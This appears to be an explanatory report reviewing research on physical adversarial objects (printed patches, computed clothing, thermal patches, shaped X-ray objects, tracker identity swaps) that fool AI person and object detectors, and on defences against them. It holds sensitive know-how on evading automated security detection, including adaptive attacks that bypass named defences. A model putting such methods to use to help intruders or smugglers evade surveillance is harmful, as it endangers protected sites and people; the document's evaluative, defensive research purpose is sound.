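Clothing is harder to use than a flat patch because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports tests on video of people walking in printed shirts. In test images with people and places not used to design the shirts, the attack made YOLOv2 fail 59% of the time and Faster R-CNN 48% of the time. These rates were about ten percentage points lower than in digital tests.

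A single printed pattern still fails when the wearer turns, because the camera sees only a distorted piece of it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that repeating a patch all over the cloth doesn't solve this. In digital tests, the 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 35% when the whole patch was visible, but random pieces of cloth covered with copies of it lowered the score only to 83%. Hu and colleagues instead searched for a continuous pattern in which any piece would fool the detector, and random pieces of theirs lowered the score to 36%.

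They then had clothes made, and filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Detector | Clothes with random colours | Clothes with the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 9% | 74% |
| YOLOv3 (with images at half size) | 0% | 70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 93% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0% | 86% |

The clothes fooled YOLOv2 almost every time from the front and back, but less often from the side, where less of the pattern was visible. These rates may overstate the danger to a real site, because Hu and colleagues counted a person as missed unless the detector drew a box that fitted them reasonably well, and a badly placed box would still have alerted the guard.

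*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists the main published physical attacks. Eight of the eleven attacks against person detectors on ordinary cameras use clothing. None of the listed attacks specifically targets a weapon detector. The search for a design that fools the detector would work the same way for guns, but a gun is much smaller than a person and often half hidden by a hand, so success rates for people are a poor guide to how easily someone could hide a gun. Those rates matter most for perimeter systems, which raise an alert when they detect a person.

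### Patterns that look ordinary

Early adversarial patterns were bright and strange enough for a guard to notice. Brown and colleagues doubted that this would always stop an attack, because people might mistake the pattern for art and many systems run without anyone checking every image. Researchers have since tried to make the patterns less conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) used simulated clothes on a three-dimensional body to design patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. These patterns evaded detection from several angles in digital and physical tests.

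Wang and colleagues' digital comparison suggests that patterns made to look natural now fool a detector almost as well as unrestricted ones. Requiring a natural appearance should weaken an attack because it limits the patterns an attacker can choose from, and in earlier attacks the difference seems to have been large. The researchers placed computer-generated people in 1,216 street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, and ran YOLOv5 on the images.

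| Clothing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 12.8% |
| The 2019 patch | 12.6% |
| The 2019 patch, repeated over all the clothing | 62.1% |
| Hu and colleagues' 2022 pattern, repeated over all the clothing | 96.9% |
| The 2023 natural-looking design | 73.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' natural-looking design | 97.5% |

The 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage in this test. The newer patterns are far stronger, so a detector's resistance to the 2019 patch should not reassure a buyer.

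Even the best design didn't remove every possible alert. YOLOv5 correctly found only 2.5% of the people wearing it, but about three-quarters of the boxes it still drew were wrong, or roughly eight misplaced or spurious boxes for every 100 people. Any of these could still bring a guard to look. Wang and colleagues made real clothes from their design and filmed people wearing them. The success rate was above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

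Huang and colleagues designed clothing to fool detectors that use cameras mounted high above the ground, as many security cameras are. In physical tests on YOLOv5, the clothing succeeded 74.8% of the time and reduced the average confidence score from 0.84 to 0.39. They optimised it to make the detector miss many frames in a row, which makes it harder for a system to recover by combining detections from different frames.

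### Thermal cameras

A printed colour pattern has little effect on a thermal camera, so an object has to change the apparent temperature of parts of the body to fool one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, review earlier attempts to do this by heating or insulating small areas. Heat spreads and blurs the edges of the pattern, and fine details disappear with distance because thermal cameras have low resolution. A fixed pattern can also stop working when the wearer moves from a street to woodland, because the background looks different in the thermal image.

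Chen and colleagues built a patch that can switch between patterns to suit the background. In digital tests on thermal images, it had a 95.6% success rate against person detection. A fixed version averaged 76.6% in physical tests, and switching patterns raised the rate to as much as 91.6%. Most of the researchers work at a Chinese military university, and they intend the technology for the battlefield. The patch is therefore better evidence of what a well-funded opponent could do than of what a typical intruder would use. Other researchers have designed clothing to fool ordinary and thermal cameras at the same time.

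### Shaped objects in X-ray images

Surface colours disappear in an X-ray scanner too, so Liu and colleagues searched for shapes instead of coloured patterns. They wrote a formula that approximates how a scanner would show a shape, which let them run the search on a computer. The software also chose where to put the objects in the bag, but couldn't place them over the prohibited item. Without that rule, the test would partly have measured how well the objects covered the item, which doesn't require an adversarial shape.

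In digital tests with images of knives and scissors, objects with computed shapes and positions cut the average precision of four detectors from 65–74% to 19–23%. Similar objects without the computed shapes and positions left it at 53–68%, so the computation caused most of the drop. In a second collection, the computed objects had little effect on the detection of some larger items, such as laptops. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that the detector still has plenty of evidence for it.

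The researchers then made real objects, packed them in containers with everyday items and took 80 images with a commercial scanner. The table gives the average precision of two detectors they had trained separately from the one used to design the objects.

| Position of the adversarial objects | DOAM (designed for X-ray images) | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None in the container | 91.4% | 95.4% |
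| Best position found by the search | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| Shifted or turned slightly from there | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| Random | 76.2% | 75.6% |

The attack was much less effective when the objects moved even slightly. A person can choose how to pack a bag but can't easily stop things from shifting on the way to the scanner, so the last two rows are probably a better guide to the risk than the second. Liu and colleagues had no access to the scanner manufacturer's detection software, so their results show that the computed shapes still work in a real scan, but not that they would fool the software an airport uses.

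## Do adversarial objects work outside the laboratory?

Some adversarial objects work outside the laboratory, but less reliably than digital tests suggest. Digital tests insert the pattern into a photograph exactly as computed, but a physical pattern has to work despite distortion from printing, the camera lens and body movement. In the physical tests below, success rates range from zero to 99%.

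### Patches that failed once printed

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues computed patches for a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They pasted the patches into photographs, then printed the patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and photographed the real objects from half a metre away. The table gives the average confidence score for the five objects.

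| Detector | No patch | Patch pasted into the photograph | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

At a threshold of 0.7, only one of the ten printed patches would have hidden its object. But the patches were weak even before they were printed, since the digital versions would have hidden only four or five objects. Biton and colleagues used two standard attacks with default settings, so their result is a fair guide to what an attacker can do with off-the-shelf software, but it doesn't show what a skilled attacker could achieve.

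Their next experiment supports that reading. They projected patches onto the objects and adjusted them using the camera's recordings. YOLOv3's score for the stop sign fell to 0, compared with 1.00 for a printed patch, and its score for the car fell to 0.16, compared with 0.96. The detector was therefore just as easy to fool in the real world once the software had accurate information about how the patch would look there. But a projector aimed at a stationary object is of little use to someone walking past a camera. The attack was also fragile, since the car's score rose to 0.59 when the researchers took the higher score from two lenses side by side.

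Two other studies tested both digital and printed patches on vehicles seen from above. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that strips around a car worked best in digital tests, but a patch on its roof worked best in tests with printed patches. A defender who relies on digital tests may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

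Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, stuck a printed decal on two model vehicles and photographed them as if from 21 to 49 metres up. The decal failed in all 21 photographs, which rules out a true success rate above 13.3% with 95% confidence. The researchers' simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that printing made any difference. The photographs covered seven poses, and if each pose counts as one test, the upper limit rises to about 35%. In closer photographs, outside the planned range, the decal worked in one of two attempts.

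In the same study's simulated tests on four detectors, a decal of the same size with no computed pattern accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the adversarial patch's apparent success. Any patch can cause some misses simply by covering part of its target. A success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the rate for an ordinary object of the same size.

### Why do patterns get weaker?

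Colour is the most obvious cause. Biton and colleagues found that 99% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of the printed one. However, this figure counts even tiny changes, and 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. When Shrestha and colleagues limited one patch to colours their printer could produce, it became stronger against some models and weaker against others in simulation. The printer's limited range of colours therefore seems to matter less than differences between the intended and printed colours. The camera then alters the colours further through exposure, noise suppression and compression.

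Distance blends neighbouring colours, which destroys the fine detail in an adversarial pattern. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal viewed from almost directly overhead fooled a model that outlines vehicles 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that printed patches also weakened over a much shorter range, with the detector's average precision under attack rising from 60% close to the camera to 85% at 9 metres.

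Distance can also help the attacker, because distant objects are already hard to detect, as the stop signs were in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Biton and colleagues' projected patches typically cut the detector's score for the model car by less than 1% at half a metre and by 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a patch.

A change of angle hides part of the pattern and distorts the rest. Cloth also folds, and clothing sits differently on each body. The newest designs are much less affected by angle than older ones. In physical tests by Wang and colleagues, the success rate of the natural-looking clothing from 2023 varied widely as the wearer turned, while their own design remained effective at most angles.

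*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports these problems more openly than most papers. The researchers displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The patches' effect generally weakened with distance, but it varied erratically. On real people, the patches failed in most cases when the wearer moved or turned.

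Attacks are also harder when the attacker doesn't know which detector is in use. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that a patch designed on YOLOv2 cut that detector's average precision to 16% in digital tests, but left Faster R-CNN at 71% and the largest version of YOLOv5 at 78%. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors the patches weren't designed on, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Other teams have presumably left out failures without mentioning them, so published success rates are probably higher than a new attacker should expect.

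### The strongest physical results

Clothing has produced the most worrying results, because it covers much more of the body than a patch. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), two actors wore a shirt and trousers with a computed pattern and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. The detector Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of frames. When they walked towards or away from the camera, the miss rate averaged 99% across distances. The sample is small, since the published percentages for the turning test are consistent with a total of 128 frames.

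Zhang and colleagues also tested the clothes on altered versions of the detector. Clothes designed only on the original Faster R-CNN succeeded in just 5% of frames against a version trained to resist attacks. Clothes designed on three versions together succeeded in 65% of frames against that same version, and in at least 65% against eight others with different defences. An attacker can therefore make clothing work on more detectors by designing it on several. But all ten versions shared the same basic detector, so the physical test doesn't show that the clothes would fool an unrelated product.

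*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports a larger test, which used a visible-light camera and a thermal camera together. Researchers filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from every side and at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and took 5,220 pairs of images from the 116 videos. The adversarial clothing's success rates against five detectors ranged from 61% to 79%, compared with 9% to 20% for ordinary clothes. Its average success rate was nearly 30 percentage points below the 99.6% measured in digital tests, but the attack still worked in most frames.

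The study's results are also strong for detectors not used in the design of the pattern, though the published table covers only digital tests. A pattern designed on several detectors fooled four others in 76% to 99% of cases. Patterns designed on a single detector were much less dependable, and one fooled YOLOv11 only 1% of the time.

Clothing designed only for thermal cameras performed similarly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports success rates against YOLOv9 of 80% indoors and 77% outdoors. The rates were 7% and 8% for ordinary clothes, and 27% and 23% for clothes with the same kind of thermal patches in random positions, so most of the effect came from the computed arrangement. The success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, a short distance for a camera monitoring a fence.

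Other physical tests are better treated as illustrations. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, and describe the success rates as high. But the volunteers stood only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, and few security cameras get that close to an intruder. The paper also doesn't name the detector used in those trials, and its extensive results on transfer between detectors come from digital tests.

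The tests show that adversarial clothing can hide a person from a known detector in most frames at short range. The evidence is much weaker for long distances and unfamiliar detectors. The three clothing studies ran publicly available detectors on the researchers' own recordings, so none measured whether a complete security system would have raised an alert.

### From a missed frame to a missed intruder

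Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that making a person disappear from one frame may achieve little if the system detects the same person again a moment later. They describe five stages of testing: digital images, physical tests at close range, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. Most papers cover only the early stages.

Suppose clothing hides its wearer from a detector in 96% of frames, and each frame is independent. The probability of 60 misses in a row, or 2.4 seconds of video at 25 frames a second, is $0.96^{60}$, or about 9%. If the clothing works in only 75% of frames, the probability falls to about one in 30 million.

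The calculation exaggerates the protection that extra frames provide, partly because real frames aren't independent. Clothing that hides the wearer from the detector when seen from the front may work in every frame as they walk towards the camera, then fail in every frame when they turn. A system that waits for a detection to persist may also ignore one or two isolated detections.

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that a hiding attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect tracking, and adds that no attack on a detector had managed this. That figure appears to apply to a person the system is already tracking, whose track survives brief gaps in detection. If the detector misses a person from the start, the system never creates a track, so the 98%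 requirement may not protect a site against an intruder who arrives in clothing designed to fool the detector.

Most trackers predict where each person will be in the next frame and match new boxes to the predictions, which can go wrong when two people are close together. Wang, Man and colleagues showed that a person can exploit this through movement alone, making the tracker transfer their identity number to someone nearby. In simulation, the attack always worked on the tracker it was designed for and worked up to 93% of the time on five others. When people tried simplified versions of the movements in real life, the attack worked up to 45% of the time.

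After an identity swap, the system still detects both people, so a fence alarm would still sound. The swap causes harm when guards are following a suspect and the suspect's label moves to a bystander, or when software suppresses repeat alarms for a "subject" who is now a different person.

Printed patches might cause similar confusion. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that makes the detector draw a false box overlapping the real person, so the tracker may attach the person's identity to the wrong box. The paper measures this effect in digital tests. Its physical demonstrations show that the effect can occur, but it gives no success rates for them.

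### Has anyone used one against a real security system?

The published research contains no clear example of someone using an adversarial object against a working security system. Dela Cruz and colleagues' survey, which covers work from 2017 to 2026, cites experiments but no such incident.

That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. The survey covers technical papers, and a company that discovered such an attack would have little reason to publish it. The operator might also never learn of a successful hiding attack. Investigators could find the object if they caught the person wearing it, but they would have to recognise that a strange shirt was designed to fool the detector.

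There is better evidence that people evade detectors by simple means than with adversarial objects. In NIST's example of fraudulent web pages, the attackers used cropping, masking and blurring. People who want to get past a camera have equally simple options.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

A test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows that ordinary props can fool an AI detector. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. DARPA wanted a system that could spot people approaching a squad in a city. Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

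All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

These tricks worked for different reasons. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but the detector had learned from people walking and didn't recognise them. More varied training data could fix that. The box is harder to fix because a camera can't see a person through cardboard, so even a better person detector might report nothing. The site would need a rule about moving boxes or a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light.

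The test is weak evidence of how often a current detector would fail. It involved one system trained on a few days of data, and the account doesn't include a detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results didn't represent what AI could do in 2023. The Marines had also spent six days with the system, which is more practice than most intruders get. Even so, they didn't need a computer or any knowledge of the model's weights to evade it.

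### Who would need a computed pattern?

Someone carrying a gun into a school usually wouldn't need an adversarial pattern to evade detection, because they can keep the gun hidden until they start shooting, as the Antioch student did, according to Omnilert. The pattern would help only after the gun came out, when the people in the room could see it anyway.

A person trying to avoid a face watch list can wear a mask or look down. These methods attract attention at places such as border posts, where officers ask travellers to show their faces, so a less noticeable disguise would be more useful there. Someone who wants to cause false alerts has even less need for a computed pattern. In Maryland, a crumpled crisp bag triggered a false alert that brought armed police to a student.

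Smugglers have more to gain from adversarial objects, because in Liu and colleagues' tests, computer-designed shapes hid items from X-ray detectors better than similar ordinary objects did. The shapes are less reliable once they shift in the bag, but a smuggler who loses only one bag in several might accept that risk.

Computed clothing would make most sense for an intruder who must cross open ground in view of a person detector, possibly more than once. Someone in patterned clothes just looks like a person, whereas a moving cardboard box would alarm any guard or passer-by who saw it. This advantage matters only if software alone monitors the video, because a guard watching it live would see the intruder at once. The intruder also needs to know roughly which detector the site uses and be able to test the clothes beforehand.

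Military forces, intelligence services and well-organised thieves are most likely to meet those conditions. A site that expects such opponents should test its system with clothing designed to fool its own detector. Most schools and businesses would learn more, at much lower cost, by having staff walk past the cameras in long coats, crawl past them, and move past them hidden under a cardboard box.

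## Can detectors be hardened against adversarial objects?

Engineers can make a detector much harder to fool with a small printed patch, but clothing that covers most of the body still defeats most published defences. A defence that works well against a pattern computed for an undefended detector may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the pattern with knowledge of the defence.

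### Removing the suspicious pattern

The most common defence finds the patch and covers it before the detector processes the picture. Software scores each part of the picture for how unusual it is, then blacks out, blurs or fills in the parts that score above a set limit. If the patch is small, the detector can usually still recognise the person from the rest of the picture.

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to decide what counts as unusual. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) searches for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Jedi searches for areas whose pixel values vary unpredictably. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second network trained on pictures of patches. All four methods depend on patches having some property that ordinary clothes and backgrounds lack. The two trained methods also depend on new patches resembling those in their training pictures.

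Some defences work inside the detector instead. A detector converts the picture into layers of numbers, and an adversarial patch often produces far larger numbers than an ordinary object does. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) caps these numbers so that a few regions can't outweigh the rest of the picture. It relies on the assumption that an attack needs extremely large numbers to succeed.

Rebuilding the picture avoids having to define a patch in advance. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. The method divides the frame into a chessboard of 32 by 32 squares. The model fills in the white squares using the black ones as context, then does the reverse, and the two sets of filled-in squares form a new picture. Software compares this with the original and replaces only the pixels that changed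 a lot. The method assumes that the model will closely reproduce ordinary content but not an adversarial pattern, because its training pictures contained none.

The DISPATCH defence raised average precision from 69% to 89%, averaged over three detectors and three attacks. Ma and colleagues also filmed a person with a printed patch 12 inches square, and the defence cut the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 from 80–100% to 17–26%, depending on the light. They counted the person as hidden unless the detector's score exceeded 0.9, so a site with a lower threshold would miss fewer people, with or without the defence. DISPATCH takes 0.32 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, or about three frames a second, so they recommend it mainly for recorded or nearly live video.

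### The 2025 benchmark

Developers often choose the attacks and settings used to test their own defences, which makes results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 defences. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to compute 94 types of patch, and pasted the patches into photographs to make 94,000 images.

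For seven of the defences, the table shows how well detectors found people during hiding attacks. The first column of scores gives the average over detectors and attacks, and the second gives the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | Method | Average precision, mean | Average precision, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | |
| NutNet | masks blocks that a model of clean images can't reproduce | 76.5% | 55.8% |
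| PAD | masks regions that differ from their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | smooths abrupt changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | trained patch outliner | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | fills in unpredictable areas | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The best three defences more than double the undefended score but don't restore normal performance. Ma and colleagues measured scores of 91% to 96% for three detectors on unattacked photographs from one of the same collections. A defence can also lower the score. NutNet reduced YOLOv7's score under attack from 65.1% to 63.7%.

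Some of the better-performing defenses are too slow for live video. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet and 44 milliseconds for SAC.

NAPGuard outlined the patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A vendor's patch detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for a count of the people the detector still finds under attack.

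Natural-looking patches were weaker attacks but harder to remove. One kind left undefended detectors at 73%, which SAC didn't improve and NutNet raised only to 81%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how little these patches resemble the ones the defences were built for. When they retrained three defences on their larger collection, average precision rose by about 15 points. The benefit partly carried over to attacks outside the collection. Against one such attack, SAC improved from 4% to 71%, but another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18% to 22%.

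The physical tests used 30 printed patches and 540 frames taken with a phone. The defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, and they improved as the light got brighter. Methods that had done well in the digital tests generally did well here too, except for PAD, because it often mistook people for patches and masked them.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An adaptive attacker optimises a pattern against the defence and the detector together, so that the pattern still lowers the detector's score after the defence has cleaned the image. Masking can obstruct this optimisation because each pixel is either masked or not, and a slight change to the pattern usually doesn't alter which pixels are masked. One solution is to treat the masking step as if it changed nothing when calculating the next adjustment. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the defences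 SAC and Jedi this way in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. The attacker can also penalise whatever property the defence detects, for example by making the pattern smoother to get past LGS.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, while PAD remained fairly robust and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. They think this is because PAD's large, complex model and DIFFender's random noise make it hard for attackers to calculate how to change the patch. A more determined attacker may still manage it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes how attackers broke DiffPure, a well-known diffusion defence for image classifiers, by calculating through the entire chain of noise-removal steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) observes that developers who don't test a defence with strong, tailored attacks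 often overstate its robustness.

DISPATCH's robustness to adaptive attacks is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that penalised patterns for changing when the diffusion model rebuilt them. With the defence on, the detector's average precision stayed at about 90%, as high as with an ordinary patch. But the attack may just have been weak. Unlike the attack on DiffPure, it didn't search directly for patterns that still fool the detector after rebuilding.

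### Why does clothing defeat defences built for patches?

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 clothing study first tested the FNC defense against a patch of the usual size, with sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. FNC kept the detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37% without a defense. The researchers then made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed it to counter FNC. Against this patch, FNC gave no significant benefit.

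The simplified detector from earlier, which adds up evidence from 100 regions of a person, shows why a ceiling on extreme signals would stop a small patch but not clothing that covers most of the body. A normal region contributes 0.05. A patch covering ten regions had to make each contribute −0.7, which a ceiling would prevent. Clothing that covers 90 regions has to make each contribute only −0.05. The total is then −4 and the confidence 0.02, and a ceiling would not change this because no region's signal is stronger than usual.

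Masking also fails, because it hides most of the person along with the adversarial pattern. If the software covers all 90 regions, the ten that remain add up to 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.62, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 raises no alert.

The table shows, for each defence, the attack success rates against Faster R-CNN in the study's filmed test, where two actors turned in front of a camera. The last column is for the set of clothes designed using three versions of the detector: undefended, protected by FNC, and adversarially trained (trained on attacked pictures).

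| Defence | Clothes designed on the undefended detector | Clothes designed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| APE (limits internal signals) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| UDF (adds a computed frame around the picture) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD (masks unpredictable areas) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
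| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |

SAC and NAPGuard gave the same results as the undefended detector, which suggests that neither recognised the clothing as a patch. NAPGuard was among the best defences against patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, so a good score there is little evidence that a defence works against clothing.

LGS and IDBD blocked most of the attacks in the first column but few in the second, even though the attackers hadn't used either defence when designing the attacks. So an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a site uses. When the actors faced the camera directly, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

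### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of the picture. At each step, the software computes an attack on the current detector, then adjusts the weights so that the detector gives the right answer anyway. Formally, it searches for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

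where $x$ is a training picture, $y$ the correct answer, $\delta$ an allowed change to the picture and $L$ the size of the detector's error. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move and the outer minimum is the defender's response. The method makes no assumption about what a patch looks like, but it does depend on which changes $\delta$ the developer allows.

The adversarially trained detector in the clothing study was the most robust of the nine, even though its training had used only faint changes spread over the whole picture, at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

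*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to physical attacks. It places a patch at random on about half the objects in each training picture and divides the patch into 64 pieces. It keeps the 32 pieces where a change would most affect the detector's error, and adds faint noise over the whole picture. Under adaptive attack, Faster R-CNN trained this way scored 77.6% against the 2019 handheld patch, 60.2% against Hu and colleagues' 2022 clothing pattern and 56.4% against the 2023 camouflage design. None of the ten defences using other methods exceeded 6% against either type of clothing.

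Training on ordinary square patches alone produced scores below 2% against clothing, so the faint noise and the choice of pieces were essential. Using patches twice as wide cut the score against the 2022 pattern from 51% to 25%, perhaps because a large patch hides so much of the object that the detector can't learn from what is left.

The gains vary between detectors. With the same kind of training, DN-DETR scored only 17% against the 2022 pattern. Li and colleagues didn't test any YOLO models.

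### The wavelet defence

In April 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined adversarial training with a new method of masking. It uses a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly brightness varies at different scales. For a block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, the transform calculates

$$\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\qquad \frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\qquad \frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

One way to harden a detector is to blur areas of unusually high contrast before it searches the frame for objects. Software divides the frame into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with values $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and calculates the differences between the columns, rows and diagonals of each block. It also calculates $(a+b+c+d)/2$, which becomes one pixel in a picture half the size. Repeating the process on the smaller pictures measures contrast across blocks 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. Adversarial patterns usually have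 much more contrast at these scales than ordinary scenes, so the software blurs any area whose contrast exceeds a limit. It runs the detector on the original frame and on three versions with different amounts of blurring, then merges the boxes that the detector draws around objects.

An attacker can avoid the blurring by using a low-contrast pattern, which cut average precision to 59% when masking was the only defense. Adversarial training is meant to close that gap by making the detector resistant to faint changes. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in digital tests with adaptive attacks.

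| Defence | No attack | 2019 held patch | T-shirt patch | 2022 clothing pattern | 2023 camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (faint changes only) | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Wavelet masking | 96.3% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Both | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The combination is far better than either part alone. Zhang, Chang and colleagues report that it beat earlier defences by an average of 22 points, but they didn't compare it with PBCAT. Li and colleagues' results from very similar tests suggest that the new defence is about ten points better than PBCAT against the held patch and the 2022 pattern, and slightly worse against camouflage. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the papers on both defences and on both clothing attacks in the table, so tests by an unconnected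 group would be valuable.

The reasoning behind the combination also has a gap. The researchers prove that a faint change to the picture produces only small wavelet differences. The defence depends on the converse, that any pattern with small wavelet differences is faint, which doesn't follow. Changing a shirt from plain black to plain white alters each of its pixels as much as possible but creates no wavelet differences inside the shirt. Broad areas of colour could therefore escape the blurring while being much stronger than the faint changes used in training. Camouflage has such areas, which may be one reason it was the most successful attack.

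In tests on video of people in real adversarial clothes, the combined defence scored 100%. But the clothes had been designed for an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, so the wavelet masking had almost no room to improve the result. Nobody in the study wore clothes designed to beat the combined defence. Physical attacks are not always easier to stop than digital ones, though the researchers expect them to be. In the 2025 clothing study, Jedi was the best of the nine defences digitally against the clothes designed on three versions, but only fifth best in the physical test.

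Protection also depends on the detector. With the combined defence, FCOS, another standard detector, scored 32% against camouflage. Adversarial training reduced YOLOv8's accuracy so much that the researchers replaced the part of the network that extracts features. With the full defence, the modified YOLOv8 scored only 65% on unattacked photographs. This is a serious drawback because many security systems use YOLO models.

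Attacks have continued to improve. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, published in May 2026, reports success rates of at least 70% against eight defences, including PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi. Wang and colleagues presented their natural-looking clothing in August but report no tests of it against defended detectors, so it is unknown how well the wavelet defence would stop it.

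### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The defences above have only been shown to resist the attacks that researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that it resists every attack within stated limits, including ones nobody has invented yet. The best-known method, double masking, works on classifiers that give one label to a whole image.

The defense starts with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a certain size, wherever the patch is. The software applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies the copies. If all the copies get the same label, it accepts that label. If they disagree, it adds every possible second mask, one at a time, to each copy with a minority label, and accepts that label if it stays the same every time.

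The proof requires the clean image $x$ to get its correct label $y$ under every pair of masks $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$f(x \odot M_1 \odot M_2) = y$$

where $\odot$ means applying a mask. If that holds, no single patch within the size limit can change the final answer. One of the first masks must hide the patch, and that copy keeps the correct label whatever the second mask covers. A copy with a wrong label owes it to a visible patch, so the label changes when the second mask covers the patch.

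The condition is hard to meet because two masks can hide much of a small object. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that standard double masking could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign images. Training the classifier on doubly masked signs raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Each image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of 36 masks and one for each pair of masks. At 22.5 milliseconds a run, the speed of Faster R-CNN in the wavelet study, that would take 15 seconds. *CertMask* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation, with the amount growing only in proportion to the number of masks, but it still requires the patch size in advance and doesn't yet cover video.

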